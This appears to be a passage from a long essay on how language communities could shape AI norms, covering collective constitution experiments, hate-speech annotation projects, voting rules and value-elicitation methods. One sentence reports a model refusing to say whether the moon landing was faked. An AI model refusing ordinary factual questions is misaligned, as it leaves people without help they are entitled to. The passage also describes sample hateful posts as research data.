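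The organisers used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that written principles couldn't fulfil, such as keeping the AI up to date with current events.

To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants into groups by how they had voted, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement *s*:

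GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus, and each *P* is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the score is 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's charter would have 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

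Multiplying the two figures protects a group from a larger one that disagrees with it. But the groups were based on voting patterns, not language or ethnicity, and the survey company couldn't balance the sample by race. As in the Swiss survey, a small language community would have had too few members to affect the result much. The method also removed the most contested questions. Statements that put the common good above individual rights failed because the groups disagreed, and so did statements that put individual rights above the common good.

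The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as training instructions. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's charter, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The team then trained two models that differed only in their charter. The models scored about the same on language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's charter showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested. It also explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was fake, while the other model refused to answer.

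According to Peter and Devlin, Anthropic adopted only one of the public's principles in its later models. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, published in March 2024, confirms that the company added one principle from the experiment, telling Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities, and kept most of its 2023 principles unchanged. This single addition is a fair measure of how much control the public had, though it understates how far the public and Anthropic agreed, since about half of the public's ideas were already in Anthropic's charter. Anthropic presented the project as an exploration and hadn't promised to adopt the results. All the participants were American, so speakers elsewhere had no say.

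In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document. Abiri (2026) writes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that Anthropic never mentions the experiment in this document and includes none of its lessons. The claim about the lessons seems too strong, because Anthropic does ask Claude in the document to draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints with equal rigour, which resembles the public's wish for balance. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the public influenced that request.

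Anthropic has continued to ask for input, and *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, which it published in May 2026, describes discussions with people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One session led researchers to give Claude a tool that reminded it of its ethical commitments, and misbehaviour fell in several internal tests. Input can therefore have real effects, but the company says only that it hopes the discussions "might inform" Claude's charter and training, and it still decides which suggestions to try.

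### Can outsiders hold a company to its published principles?

Supporters of central models can reply that outsiders don't need control if the builder publishes its principles and outsiders can tell when it breaks them. Anthropic calls its 2026 charter the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, and has promised to keep a current version online and to be open about where Claude departs from it. In September 2026 Anthropic still described its new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as trained to match the charter's values. As with the Swiss charter, a Hausa speaker who gets a one-sided answer about religion can therefore point to the sentence in the charter that the answer violates.

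The promise has gaps, though. The charter covers Anthropic's main public models but not all of its specialised ones. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also allows Anthropic to train on more specific guidelines without publishing them widely, although these must be consistent with the charter. The document is also hard for the public to use. It runs to 84 pages and is written mainly for Claude, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. A speaker of a small language would have to read it, probably in English, and work out what a general principle implies for a word like *aboki*.

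The bigger weakness is that Anthropic can change the principles whenever it likes. Abiri argues that voluntary principles last until they become inconvenient, and that publishing a document doesn't make its authors accountable to the people it affects. Publication helps people who want Anthropic to follow its charter, but does little for a community that thinks the charter is wrong.

A contract can give outsiders more power. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri points out that the charter didn't apply to military versions of Claude, so the contract set the actual limits. Language communities could try using contracts too. If a company wanted recordings that only Te Hiku has, Te Hiku could demand a veto over any model trained on them.

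## Who within a language group decides what counts as harmful

If Te Hiku won a veto over a company's model, someone at Te Hiku would still have to decide which faults justified using it. Every community that builds a model has this problem, whoever owns the data. Most recruit a few speakers to label examples as harmful or harmless, and those labels become the standard for everyone else who speaks the language.

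### How three people's labels become a standard

AfriHate, the source of the *aboki* example, contains 90,437 posts in 15 languages. At most 78 people labelled them. Seven of the languages, including Nigerian Pidgin, isiZulu and Hausa, had only three annotators each, though tens of millions of people speak Hausa. Amharic had the most annotators, 11, but only four of them labelled each post.

More people had a say at the start, in choosing the keywords to search for. Muhammad and colleagues asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial words, and social media influencers invited their followers to add more through an anonymous form. For Hausa, this produced 36 hateful keywords and 149 abusive ones.

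Because these searches returned mostly harmless posts, the Hausa annotators first picked out the posts that looked hateful or abusive from a pool. A post that the first reader thought harmless could drop out before anyone else saw it. The first reader's judgement also counted as one of four votes on the posts that stayed in. Since Hausa had only three annotators, the first reader was probably one of them, and would then have voted twice.

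Developers train a classifier on most of the labelled posts and test it on the rest, so the same three people's judgments determine both what it learns and how it is scored. Muhammad and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines how many of the hateful posts a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a post hateful. On hateful Hausa posts, a model fine-tuned on the labels scored 80 out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, which saw only 20 examples, scored 41. These results show that the fine-tuned model learned how the three annotators judge hate, but not whether a trader in Niger would agree with them.

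Some labels barely influence the model. The Yorùbá data has only 150 hateful posts, and a model fine-tuned on it scored 7 on them, while GPT-4o scored 53. Here, an American company's model matched the local annotators' judgments more closely than the model trained on their labels.

AfriHate asks developers not to use models built on its data to remove posts automatically, and says native or near-native speakers should check the results. This is good advice, but it only works if developers follow it.

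### What the agreement scores measure

AfriHate's agreement scores range from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. The project used a version of kappa that treats all three labels (hateful, abusive and neutral) as equally likely by chance:

κ = (P_o − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

Here *P_o* is the share of label pairs that match. Somali's 0.46 means two annotators gave a post the same label about 64% of the time, and Kinyarwanda's 0.81 means they did so about 87% of the time.

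This version can overstate agreement when one label is very common. In Twi, 84% of the posts are abusive, so two people who assigned labels at random in the right proportions would match about 72% of the time, rather than a third of the time. Cohen's kappa, the measure in Masakhane's Playbook, accounts for this. *Beyond Majority Voting*, which analysed a slightly different version of the data, reports both Cohen's kappa and the share of posts on which every annotator agreed.

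| Language | Annotators in total | AfriHate's kappa | Cohen's kappa | Unanimous posts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 80 |
| Hausa | 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 76 |
| Twi | 3 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 75 |
| Igbo | 6 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 81 |
| Amharic | 11 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 53 |
| Tigrinya | 8 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 45 |
| Somali | 7 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 36 |

Agreement tends to be lower in languages with more annotators, though Igbo is an exception. A larger team may include people with different views, or it may be harder to train. Muhammad and colleagues attribute the high Hausa score partly to the first round of selection, which filtered the posts before the vote.

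### What the guidelines counted as hate

When AfriHate's annotators marked a post as hateful, they also recorded its target as ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or "other". Sexual orientation isn't on this list, although the researchers named it in the definitions they gave to GPT-4o and other models. Those definitions may have been broader than the one the annotators used.

The annotators' guidelines define hate as hatred based on "race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation, or other characteristics", and give sexual orientation as an example of what belongs under "other". An annotator who followed them would mark a homophobic post as hateful. But anyone testing how well a classifier catches homophobia can't use the target labels to find those posts.

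The "other" category is empty in six of the languages, including Hausa and Igbo. This isn't good evidence that the annotators tolerated homophobia, because the keywords may not have turned up any homophobic posts, or the annotators may have recorded them under gender. The target data also seems incomplete, since Hausa has 343 hateful posts but only 72 recorded targets. The project published each annotator's labels, so a Hausa speaker could settle the question by reading the posts that mention gay people and checking how each annotator labelled them.

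Politics has its own category as a target of hate. Kinyarwanda has 1,268 hateful posts, and annotators recorded politics as a target 1,096 times. One of the Yorùbá examples of hate insults everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party. A classifier trained on such labels could flag ordinary abuse of politicians, and some governments would benefit from that.

A Twi example that describes Ewe members of a Ghanaian political party as animals is harder to classify. The annotators recorded its target as politics. An Ewe reader might well have chosen ethnicity, but the annotators were native Twi speakers, and most Ewe people have a different first language. So recruiting native speakers of a language doesn't necessarily bring in the people insulted in it, many of whom belong to other language groups.

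### Applying a rule or recording opinions

In 2022 Paul Röttger, who later co-wrote AfriHate, and colleagues distinguished two ways to label subjective material. In the prescriptive approach, annotators apply a definition that someone else has written and put their own opinions aside. In the descriptive approach, annotators label according to their own opinions, and the project keeps the differing labels.

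Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) took the prescriptive approach to labelling 35,976 Nigerian tweets in *NAIJAHATE*. They recruited two women and two men, one each from the Hausa, Yorùbá, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, and told them to follow extensive guidelines strictly. Three of the four labelled each tweet. All three agreed on 90% of the tweets, but most came from a random sample in which about 98% were neutral, so high agreement was almost guaranteed. The agreement score corrected for chance was 0.7.

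Each tweet got only three labels, so one of the four ethnic groups was always missing. When the Fulani annotator did not label a tweet about Fulani herdsmen, people from other groups decided whether it was hateful. Strict guidelines are supposed to make this matter less, because an Igbo annotator who applies them properly should reach the same answer as a Fulani one. They also help when annotators share the prejudice that the project is trying to detect.

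Whoever writes the rule then has most of the power. Tonneau and colleagues worked at the World Bank and at universities outside Nigeria. Under their rule, a tweet is hateful only if it attacks someone over a protected characteristic such as gender or race, and other insults are merely offensive. They would probably have called the insult to the APC offensive, whereas AfriHate counts it as hate. Their search terms included names for LGBTQ+ people, but some targets were so rare that they combined LGBTQ+ people with Christians in a single "other" category, so their published categories don't separate out homophobia either.

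The descriptive approach is better for finding out what speakers think, but it depends heavily on who answers. Four people can't represent the opinions of more than 200 million Nigerians. When annotators follow a strict rule, high agreement shows that they applied it consistently, but when they give their own opinions, it shows that they hold similar ones. AfriHate falls somewhere between the two approaches, because it gave annotators a short common definition and took a majority label, but also published each annotator's labels.

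A guard model eventually needs a rule, because it has to either block a message or let it through. A chatbot that explains *aboki* needs people's opinions of the word, including how they differ by region. Recording the opinions first and then debating the rule would serve both purposes, whereas a project that starts with the rule can't recover the opinions later.

### When the people affected are afraid to take part

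For *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments*, Chakravarthi, Priyadharshini and colleagues (2021) needed people to label comments in Tamil, English and a mixture of the two. They struggled to find Tamil speakers. Even Tamils living in Europe and the United States refused, because they feared that others would assume they were LGBT+. More than 20 people dropped out after two batches of up to 100 comments each. Some found the subject too sensitive, and others didn't understand the issues and so worked slowly.

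In the end, seven people labelled the Tamil and mixed comments, and three people from a university LGBT+ society in Galway, Ireland, labelled the English ones. All ten described themselves as LGBT+ or allies, but the published breakdown doesn't show how many were allies or whether any were transgender.

The team based its definitions on earlier research and gave annotators half an hour of training, partly through YouTube videos about LGBT+ people, rather than trying to represent Tamil opinion. The subject is taboo for many Tamil speakers, and a random group of them might have called many of the comments harmless. One commenter, for example, described homosexuality as a disease. Another told the reader to consult the Bible and warned that Jesus would soon destroy the country. The team classed that comment as threatening, but a devout Christian might call it a statement about divine judgement.

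A conservative Tamil speaker could therefore fairly object that the dataset isn't typical of Tamil norms. Chakravarthi and colleagues could reply that they wanted to identify abuse, and that its targets recognise it best. That reply is convincing for comments that call for gay people to be beaten to death, but less so for the comment about the Bible, where some of the disagreement is about religion.

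Sharing an identity with the targets wasn't enough either. As with *aboki*, an annotator had to know where the writer came from. Tamil commenters used *sissy* as a polite word for "sister" and the number 9 as an insult. The Irish annotators could not have guessed either meaning, so the researchers had to explain both.

When annotators disagreed, the team held online meetings instead of counting votes. This gave anyone who noticed an insult that the others had missed a chance to explain it. But the first author, who had developed the definitions, oversaw the discussions, and a facilitator made sure the final labels followed those definitions. Annotators could therefore debate how to apply the definitions, but not whether the definitions were good.

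If they still couldn't agree, the team discarded the comment. It collected 22,824 comments and published 15,141. Many of the rest were in the wrong language, and the paper doesn't give the number discarded over disagreement. The disputed comments would have been some of the most useful, because they divided even people who were sympathetic to the project's aims.

### How a majority vote erases a minority view

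Most projects vote, since meetings are slow. Suppose 30% of a language's speakers find a post hateful, and a project picks *n* of them at random to label it. The chance that a majority calls it hateful is

P = Σ C(n, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(n − k), added up over every *k* greater than n/2

where *k* is the number of annotators who find the post hateful and *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose them. With three annotators, either two or all three must find it hateful, so P = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%.

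| Annotators per post | Chance that at least one finds it hateful (%) | Chance that the majority label is "hateful" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 16.3 |
| 11 | 98.0 | 7.8 |

A project with 11 annotators per post would almost always record the minority's objection, but would also almost always outvote it. Hiring more annotators improves the record of opinions but makes the final label less sensitive to the minority. Whether this is bad depends on why people disagree. If 30% of speakers object because they have misread the post, the project should outvote them, but it probably shouldn't if they are the people the post insults.

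Smaller groups do much worse. If only 5% of speakers belong to the group that a post attacks, a random panel of three includes at least one of them about 14% of the time, and they hold a majority less than 1% of the time. They would have little chance of winning a vote on a random panel of any realistic size.

The rule for ties can matter more than the number of annotators. According to the AfriHate paper, a post with four labels needs three that match. *Beyond Majority Voting*, which shares several authors with AfriHate, reports that two were enough for "hate" in five languages. If 30% of speakers find a post hateful, it has an 8.4% chance of getting that label when three of four votes are required, and a 34.8% chance when two are enough.

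Breaking ties this way protects a minority that sees hatred where others don't, but it disadvantages people who use a word affectionately. Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya, three of the five languages with this rule, have the highest shares of hateful posts in the collection, between 45% and 58%. The rule may have contributed, but the war in Ethiopia probably contributed more. Somali and Yorùbá had the same rule and low shares.

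### Training a model on the disagreement

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tests ways to keep annotators' differences for longer. It uses 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Twelve of the 13 hate speech datasets come from AfriHate, and the other is in English.

The researchers sorted annotators into groups, usually three, by how often each pair agreed on the posts both had labelled. They then gave every post a separate label for each group. A model trained on these labels learned to predict each group's label, and its final answer was the majority of those predictions.

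The researchers compared a model trained only on majority labels with three alternatives. The ensemble trains a separate model for each group. The multi-label and multitask methods each train a single model that gives a prediction for every group.

| Method | Average F1 on hate speech | Languages in which it did best (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 61.2 | 0 |
| Ensemble | 69.0 | 1 |
| Multi-label | 73.6 | 6 |
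| Multitask | 73.9 | 6 |

This looks like a large improvement, but the majority-label models seem to have been unusually weak, scoring 48.2 in Hausa and 21.0 in isiZulu. Muhammad and colleagues had fine-tuned the same base model on majority labels and reported about 81 in both languages. They went through the training data 20 times, compared with three in the later study. Over the 12 African languages that the studies share, the earlier majority-label models average about 73, almost the same as the new methods. The comparison is rough because the studies tested on different posts, but much of the improvement may come from comparing the new methods with undertrained models.

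A more basic difficulty is that the researchers scored every method by how well its final answer matched the majority label, so a higher score means a model better predicts what most annotators said. The minority's labels help it do this, but the final vote then removes them.

The method could still help a community if builders kept the separate predictions. A moderator might see that two groups would call a post harmless and one would call it hateful, and ask why. In the Hausa data, though, each "group" is one person, because only three people labelled it. Nobody could tell whether the dissenting prediction reflected a view many Hausa speakers hold or one annotator's habits.

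### Minorities within a minority

Whether a language community should have the final say over its own norms is a version of an older question about minority rights. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), defended special rights for minority cultures on liberal grounds. Susan Moller Okin replied in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999) that such rights can strengthen the men who already dominate those cultures. Together their work suggests this argument:

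1. A people whose culture a larger society has suppressed or neglected should have some power to protect it.
2. The reason is that individuals need a secure culture in order to make meaningful choices about their lives. The power therefore exists for the sake of the members.
3. Some members have more power than others, and they usually speak for the group.
4. They can use the group's rights to restrict weaker members, often at home, where outsiders don't notice.
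5. So a group's right to set norms doesn't extend to norms that sacrifice its weaker members, and those members need their own say in what the norms are.

Kymlicka distinguished external protections, which shield a group from the wider society, from internal restrictions, which a group places on its own members. He generally supported the first and opposed the second. A licence that stops a company from selling Māori recordings is an external protection. A Tamil chatbot that refused to tell a gay teenager where to find help would be close to an internal restriction. Okin thought Kymlicka's test would miss a lot of harm, because a group can respect its members' formal rights and still teach girls that they matter less than boys. A chatbot could also teach this without refusing any questions.

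A supporter of Māori guardianship could accept the first premise but easily reject the second, that the group's power exists mainly for its individual members. Te Hiku bases its authority on ancestral ties and on duties to ancestors and the living, not on what individuals need in order to choose. But those duties might lead to a similar conclusion, since the living include women, young people and gay people.

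The third and fourth premises are factual claims that will be truer of some groups than others. The Tamil project gives them some support, because fear kept people from helping with it. AfriHate provides little evidence either way.

Most of the dispute is about what follows if the argument is right, including whether outsiders should set the standard. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected that Okin's essay judged other women's religions and cultures from the outside and relied on stereotypes of them. Outsiders' standards can also misjudge language. Tonneau and colleagues found that a classifier trained on American posts flagged the Hausa for "how are you" because one of the words is spelled like an American antisemitic slur. On random Nigerian tweets, the classifier's average precision, which measures how well it ranks hateful tweets above others, was 0.6%, compared with about 34% for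 the best models trained on Nigerian data. The sample had only 49 hateful tweets, so these figures are uncertain, but the gap is very large. A gay Hausa speaker would get very little protection from the American classifier and might have ordinary greetings blocked.

Outside intervention can also provoke a reaction that silences more people. In 2021 Twitter deleted a provocative tweet by Nigeria's president about Biafran separatists. The government then banned Twitter until January 2022, which cut off the separatists' supporters along with everyone else.

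The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thought a group should mostly be free to run its own affairs as long as its members can leave. This works fairly well for a chatbot, because a Tamil speaker who dislikes one can usually open another, but it works badly for a guard model on a platform that all of the speaker's friends use. Leaving also requires an alternative, and a speaker of Hula may have no other model that understands the language.

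Okin proposed including the less powerful members of a group, especially younger women, when the group negotiates its rights. A labelling project could similarly give a vote to the people whom a post concerns. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes an existing method called jury learning, which predicts how a panel with a chosen mix of people would judge a post. A builder could put two gay Tamil speakers on every panel that considers homophobia, even though gay people make up a small share of all Tamil speakers. This doesn't remove the builder's power, but it makes the choice of people visible.

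Jury learning requires details about the annotators, such as their gender, religion and politics. In the Tamil case it would also require their sexual orientation, and people had refused to take part because they feared that others would draw conclusions about it. A local LGBT+ organisation might recruit annotators, keep their names private and pass on only their labels. But when Chakravarthi and colleagues sent their forms to many LGBT+ societies in Tamil Nadu, they got very few responses.

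## How a community's norms can be stated so that a model can learn them

Even a panel of the right people has to put its judgements in a form that a training program can use. A community without a laboratory can use an existing base model and rent computers to fine-tune it, but it has to supply the norms itself. It needs questions its speakers would ask, a record of what counts as a good answer to each, and a rule for what to do when speakers disagree. It should also keep some questions out of the training to check later whether the model follows the norms or has only memorised the examples.

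### Labels, preferences, principles and ranked values

The simplest record of a norm is a label, like the ones AfriHate's annotators gave. Labels are quick to collect and show how people judge particular cases. But labeling a post containing *aboki* as abusive doesn't show a chatbot how to answer someone who asks about the word.

A preference between two answers can capture matters of tone that people find hard to describe, but it doesn't record the reason for the choice. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example in which a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and two answers both politely ask what that means. The annotator preferred the longer answer and wrote that the shorter one seemed dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase in English. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that people like detail. The difference between those two reasons would probably matter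 a great deal to a Hausa or Māori speaker.

Asking annotators for a sentence of explanation solves much of this problem, but their explanations cover only what came up in the conversations. If a model already avoids insults, few people will think to mention it, and rare dangers will hardly appear. *Beyond Preferences* therefore combined annotators' reasons with general statements of what people want from AI, and used a language model to turn both into a charter of principles. This charter made little difference to a model's benchmark scores compared with a charter inferred from choices alone, but the model's answers emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.

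Written principles are the easiest form to read and argue about. They often leave open what to do when two of them conflict, and even the Swiss charter's 97.3% approval doesn't settle how to apply them. Their practical advantage for a small community is that they may not require any training. Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026), in *Reflect*, gave a model the principles and had it draft an answer, grade the draft, criticise it and write a final version. Models followed the principles significantly better this way, including principles quite unlike those their developers had emphasised. The revised answers could also serve as training data. The method needs a model that already understands the community's language, so it would suit Māori much better than Hula. It also takes several steps to produce each answer.

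The fourth form is a ranking of values for a concrete situation. Suppose a trader from Kano asks whether to keep calling a customer in Lagos *aboki* after the customer has objected. A speaker would choose the relevant values, perhaps friendliness and respect for the customer's wishes, rank them, and write an answer that follows from the ranking. This takes far longer than a click, and the speaker might rank the values differently if the trader were talking to a cousin.

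| Form | What it captures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Where people draw the line in particular cases | The reason, and what a good answer would be |
| Preferences | Tone and other qualities that are hard to describe | The reason, and any answer that nobody offered |
| Written principles | Reasons that people can debate, and rare dangers | How to apply them, and often which one wins in a conflict |
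| Ranked values | Which value wins in a given situation | Speed, and guidance on unrelated topics |

### How Re3Culture asked people about their values

For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected ranked values from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each country. Their dataset, Re3Culture, appeared in October 2026.

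Prolific, the recruitment website that the Swiss team used, had only dozens of annotators in China and Singapore, so the researchers hired local firms to find participants. They judged who belonged to a culture by nationality, ethnicity, residence, main language, family background and how people described themselves, with no single factor being decisive. They chose people of different ages and genders, from different regions in China and different ethnic groups in Singapore. Everyone had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded some older and poorer people.

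Participants first filled in two standard questionnaires about their values. They then chose topics, such as obligations to parents, and for each wrote three to five principles about how people should behave. Finally, they picked concrete questions and, for each one, ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer guided by the ranking, and listed responses to avoid. The dataset has over 20,000 principles and answers to more than 6,000 questions.

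The researchers asked participants separately what they personally thought was right and what they believed their community expects today, even if they disagreed with it. Labelling projects often don't make clear which of the two they want. A gay Tamil speaker who is asked whether a comment is acceptable might give opposite answers depending on which one the project means.

Participants chose questions from a pool that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had filtered. The model removed a question if it didn't require a value judgement, or if the model found little evidence on the web that people faced the situation. Questions also had to draw different answers from language models imitating members of different cultures. Participants could then use a question only if they rated it highly for importance, distinctiveness and realism. This filtering is a sensible way to save people's time in Japan, but it would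 work badly for Hula. Few Hula speakers discuss their dilemmas on the web, and a model that has learned nothing about them can't imitate one convincingly.

### Differences within a culture and between cultures

On one of the questionnaires, the average distance between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, while the distance between cultures was 0.354. Younger and older people, or people from different regions, could therefore differ almost as much as people from different countries. A random sample from a culture still represented it better than a full sample from another culture. So a community needs its own members' answers, but it can't get them from just one convenient group, such as the young people in its cities.

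Personal values and perceived community values were similar but not the same. Yao and colleagues suggest that when people judge what their community expects, they give more weight to highly visible norms and may be slow to notice changes in what its members think. Which set of values is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who asks how to behave at a funeral mostly wants to know what others expect, while someone deciding whether to marry may want to know how much people's own views vary.

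The researchers also tested whether language models could stand in for participants, which would appeal to a builder with no money. The simulated people varied less than real ones. They matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and in Singapore they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay residents better than smaller ethnic groups such as Eurasians. They also tended to reproduce what people thought their community expected rather than what people valued themselves. A builder who used them would probably miss the people most datasets already miss.

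### Why a questionnaire isn't enough

Re3Culture gives little support for the idea that a community can describe its values once, in general terms, and let the model work out the rest. It used each person's questionnaire answers to predict which of two values that person would put first in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model was used to match the values people had selected to the questionnaire's ten categories, which may have added errors, but the result is still very weak.

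Priorities change with the topic. On law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). On personal life choices, they gave self-direction much more weight than conformity (0.361 against 0.115). A charter that simply listed both values would be accurate but wouldn't help a model much with either kind of question.

Preferences have a different weakness, which is that they may reflect something other than people's values. Yao and colleagues studied conversations about values or controversial subjects in PRISM, the earlier preference dataset that Meta's researchers also used. People had explained in their own words why they preferred one answer, and a language model sorted the explanations. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Even when two answers expressed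 very different values, people rarely gave that as their reason.

This probably understates how much values mattered, since a religious person might call an answer "helpful" because it took their faith seriously. But it is still a serious problem for anyone hoping to learn a community's norms from clicks alone, because a model trained on such choices will mostly learn to be useful and accurate.

Ranked values did better in the researchers' test. A model judge rated 95.3% of participants' answers as consistent with the values they had ranked. When the researchers swapped the top two values without changing the answers, the figure fell to 84.5%. The order therefore made some difference, though most answers fitted either order. The 95.3% figure isn't surprising, because participants had just been told to write an answer that followed their ranking. It also covers only people's own answers, so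 it doesn't show that a model trained on the rankings would write similar ones.

Rankings were most similar among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic. They differed more across topics, even within a culture, so a community would have to collect rankings separately for family, work, religion and other topics.

The four cultures all have large populations, plenty of text and commercial firms that recruit annotators, so none is a small language community. The firms charged about $15 per participant-hour in China and $28.50 in Japan and Singapore, including their own costs. At those rates, four hours each from 150 people would cost between $9,000 and $17,100, a large sum for a WhatsApp group with a prize pool. Differences between groups might also be smaller among Hula's 10,000 speakers, many of whom presumably know one another, but we can't tell from Re3Culture.

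### What happens when builders combine the ratings

Once a community has collected judgements, it has to decide what to do with the disagreements. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much such decisions change the finished model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related questions. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85.3% of cases.

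The researchers then fine-tuned seven small and medium-sized models on different versions of the ratings. They varied who gave the ratings, how many points the scale had, and how they combined different people's ratings of the same answer. The table shows how much lower the models' toxicity scores were than those of models without this training.

| Scale | Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
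| Five points | All of them | −0.242 |
| Three points | All of them | −0.225 |
| Two points | All except neutral ones | −0.198 |
| Five points | The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| Five points | The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Five points | The first rater's only | −0.146 |
| Five points | Only those on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. This is a practical objection to voting, in addition to the earlier one that it erases minorities. Requiring full agreement did worst, probably in part because it discarded most of the data. But the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because averaging also leaves just one rating per answer and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. A project with little money could keep every rating at no extra cost.

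The choice of raters also mattered, though less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's, whereas the gap between keeping all ratings and taking the majority was 0.084. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. No group was close to unanimous, with internal agreement on toxicity ranging from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

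Ali and colleagues conclude that including more views makes models safer. Their evidence supports this by only one standard of safety, that of GPT-4o-mini, an American company's model that scored the toxicity of every answer. Human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but the researchers didn't ask conservatives or Germans whether they preferred the models trained on everyone's ratings. If a community disagrees with GPT-4o-mini about what is toxic, a lower toxicity score might even be a bad sign.

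Models improved less when they were trained for several things at once. Those trained only to be less toxic improved by 0.243, while those also trained to be emotionally aware improved by 0.159. A community with a long list of criteria should expect similar compromises.

### Letting speakers choose the criteria

Ali and colleagues chose the five criteria themselves, and most projects do the same. Yet deciding that "toxicity" is the thing to measure already encodes a norm. Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *CALMA*, developed a process in which people choose their own criteria. It has four stages:

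1. **Familiarize.** Participants learn what the model will be used for and practise describing answers, with examples from an unrelated subject so that the researchers don't suggest criteria to them.
2. **Interact.** They talk to the model about whatever they like within its intended use.
3. **Reflect.** They label the values they notice in its answers, first freely and then in groups of related labels.
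4. **Discuss.** They meet, compare labels, agree on a set of criteria, define each one with examples from their conversations, and rank them.

The researchers tried this with 11 students at MIT and 15 professionals in India, who were choosing criteria for a chatbot that teaches history to high school students. When the MIT students read the same short answer about Thanksgiving, one called it "factual", another "racially biased" and another an "American viewpoint". Both groups often used the word "bias", which would look like agreement in a word count, but the Indian group mostly meant religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group meant racial bias and cultural framing.

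The MIT group ended with six criteria and the Indian group with 11. Some matched closely, such as empathy and adjusting an answer to the reader's level. The Indian group also wanted the model to avoid prescribing a way of thinking and to let teachers change which school of thought it drew on. Standard tests of helpfulness and harmlessness would hardly have measured either of these.

This seems a good way to begin, and it is cheap enough for a small organisation to copy. Soni and colleagues suggest using the definitions and examples to write annotation guidelines, collect preference data or instruct a model judge. They haven't yet trained a model this way, so nobody knows how much of the discussion a model would learn.

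The process also has limits that matter for small languages. Everyone in the pilot was proficient in English and had used language models, and men were overrepresented. Only six students and twelve professionals joined the final discussions, and the Indian group lost time to technical problems. Some of its members doubted that they had reached a consensus. The second stage requires a chatbot that can converse in the community's language, and Hula speakers don't have one.

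Agreeing on criteria can also postpone disagreement about how to meet them. Two people may both want a history chatbot to give cultural context but disagree completely about whose context it should give. One participant found it hard to separate choosing a criterion from deciding how to meet it, because people notice a value when they have a position on it.

### How well models follow a description of a community

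Even if a community describes its norms well, a model still has to apply the description to new cases. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested this with 12,149 examples from 6,919 communities on Reddit, a website where people post and vote on comments. A language model summarised each community's shared values from its 50 most popular posts and described the style of each discussion. The tested models read this profile and a post, then chose which of about four comments the community had liked best.

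The best of 17 models chose correctly 40% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models were also poor at predicting how a community's votes were divided among the comments, which distributional pluralism would require. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Grok-4, are several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. Votes are an imperfect measure of values, since people also vote for jokes.

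Models did worse on communities with fewer members. That is discouraging for small language groups, although Reddit's smallest forums probably still have more written about them online than Hula does. Models also predicted preferences better from raw conversations than from a summary, and did worst when they had only basic facts about the forum. So a community that writes a charter should probably attach real examples to each principle, as participants did in CALMA.

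Lin and Wei also found that a model can seem to understand a community when it doesn't. In another task, models had to identify which community had produced a set of votes. GPT-4o did 92% as well without seeing the votes as it did with them, presumably because it recognised the subject of the post. Similarly, a chatbot that can discuss Māori customs may know very little about what Māori speakers would want it to say.

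### Many models, each with one view

If all of this worked and hundreds of communities each built a model that followed their norms, models would vary far more than they do today, when most people use a few similar chatbots. Any one person might still see little of that variety.

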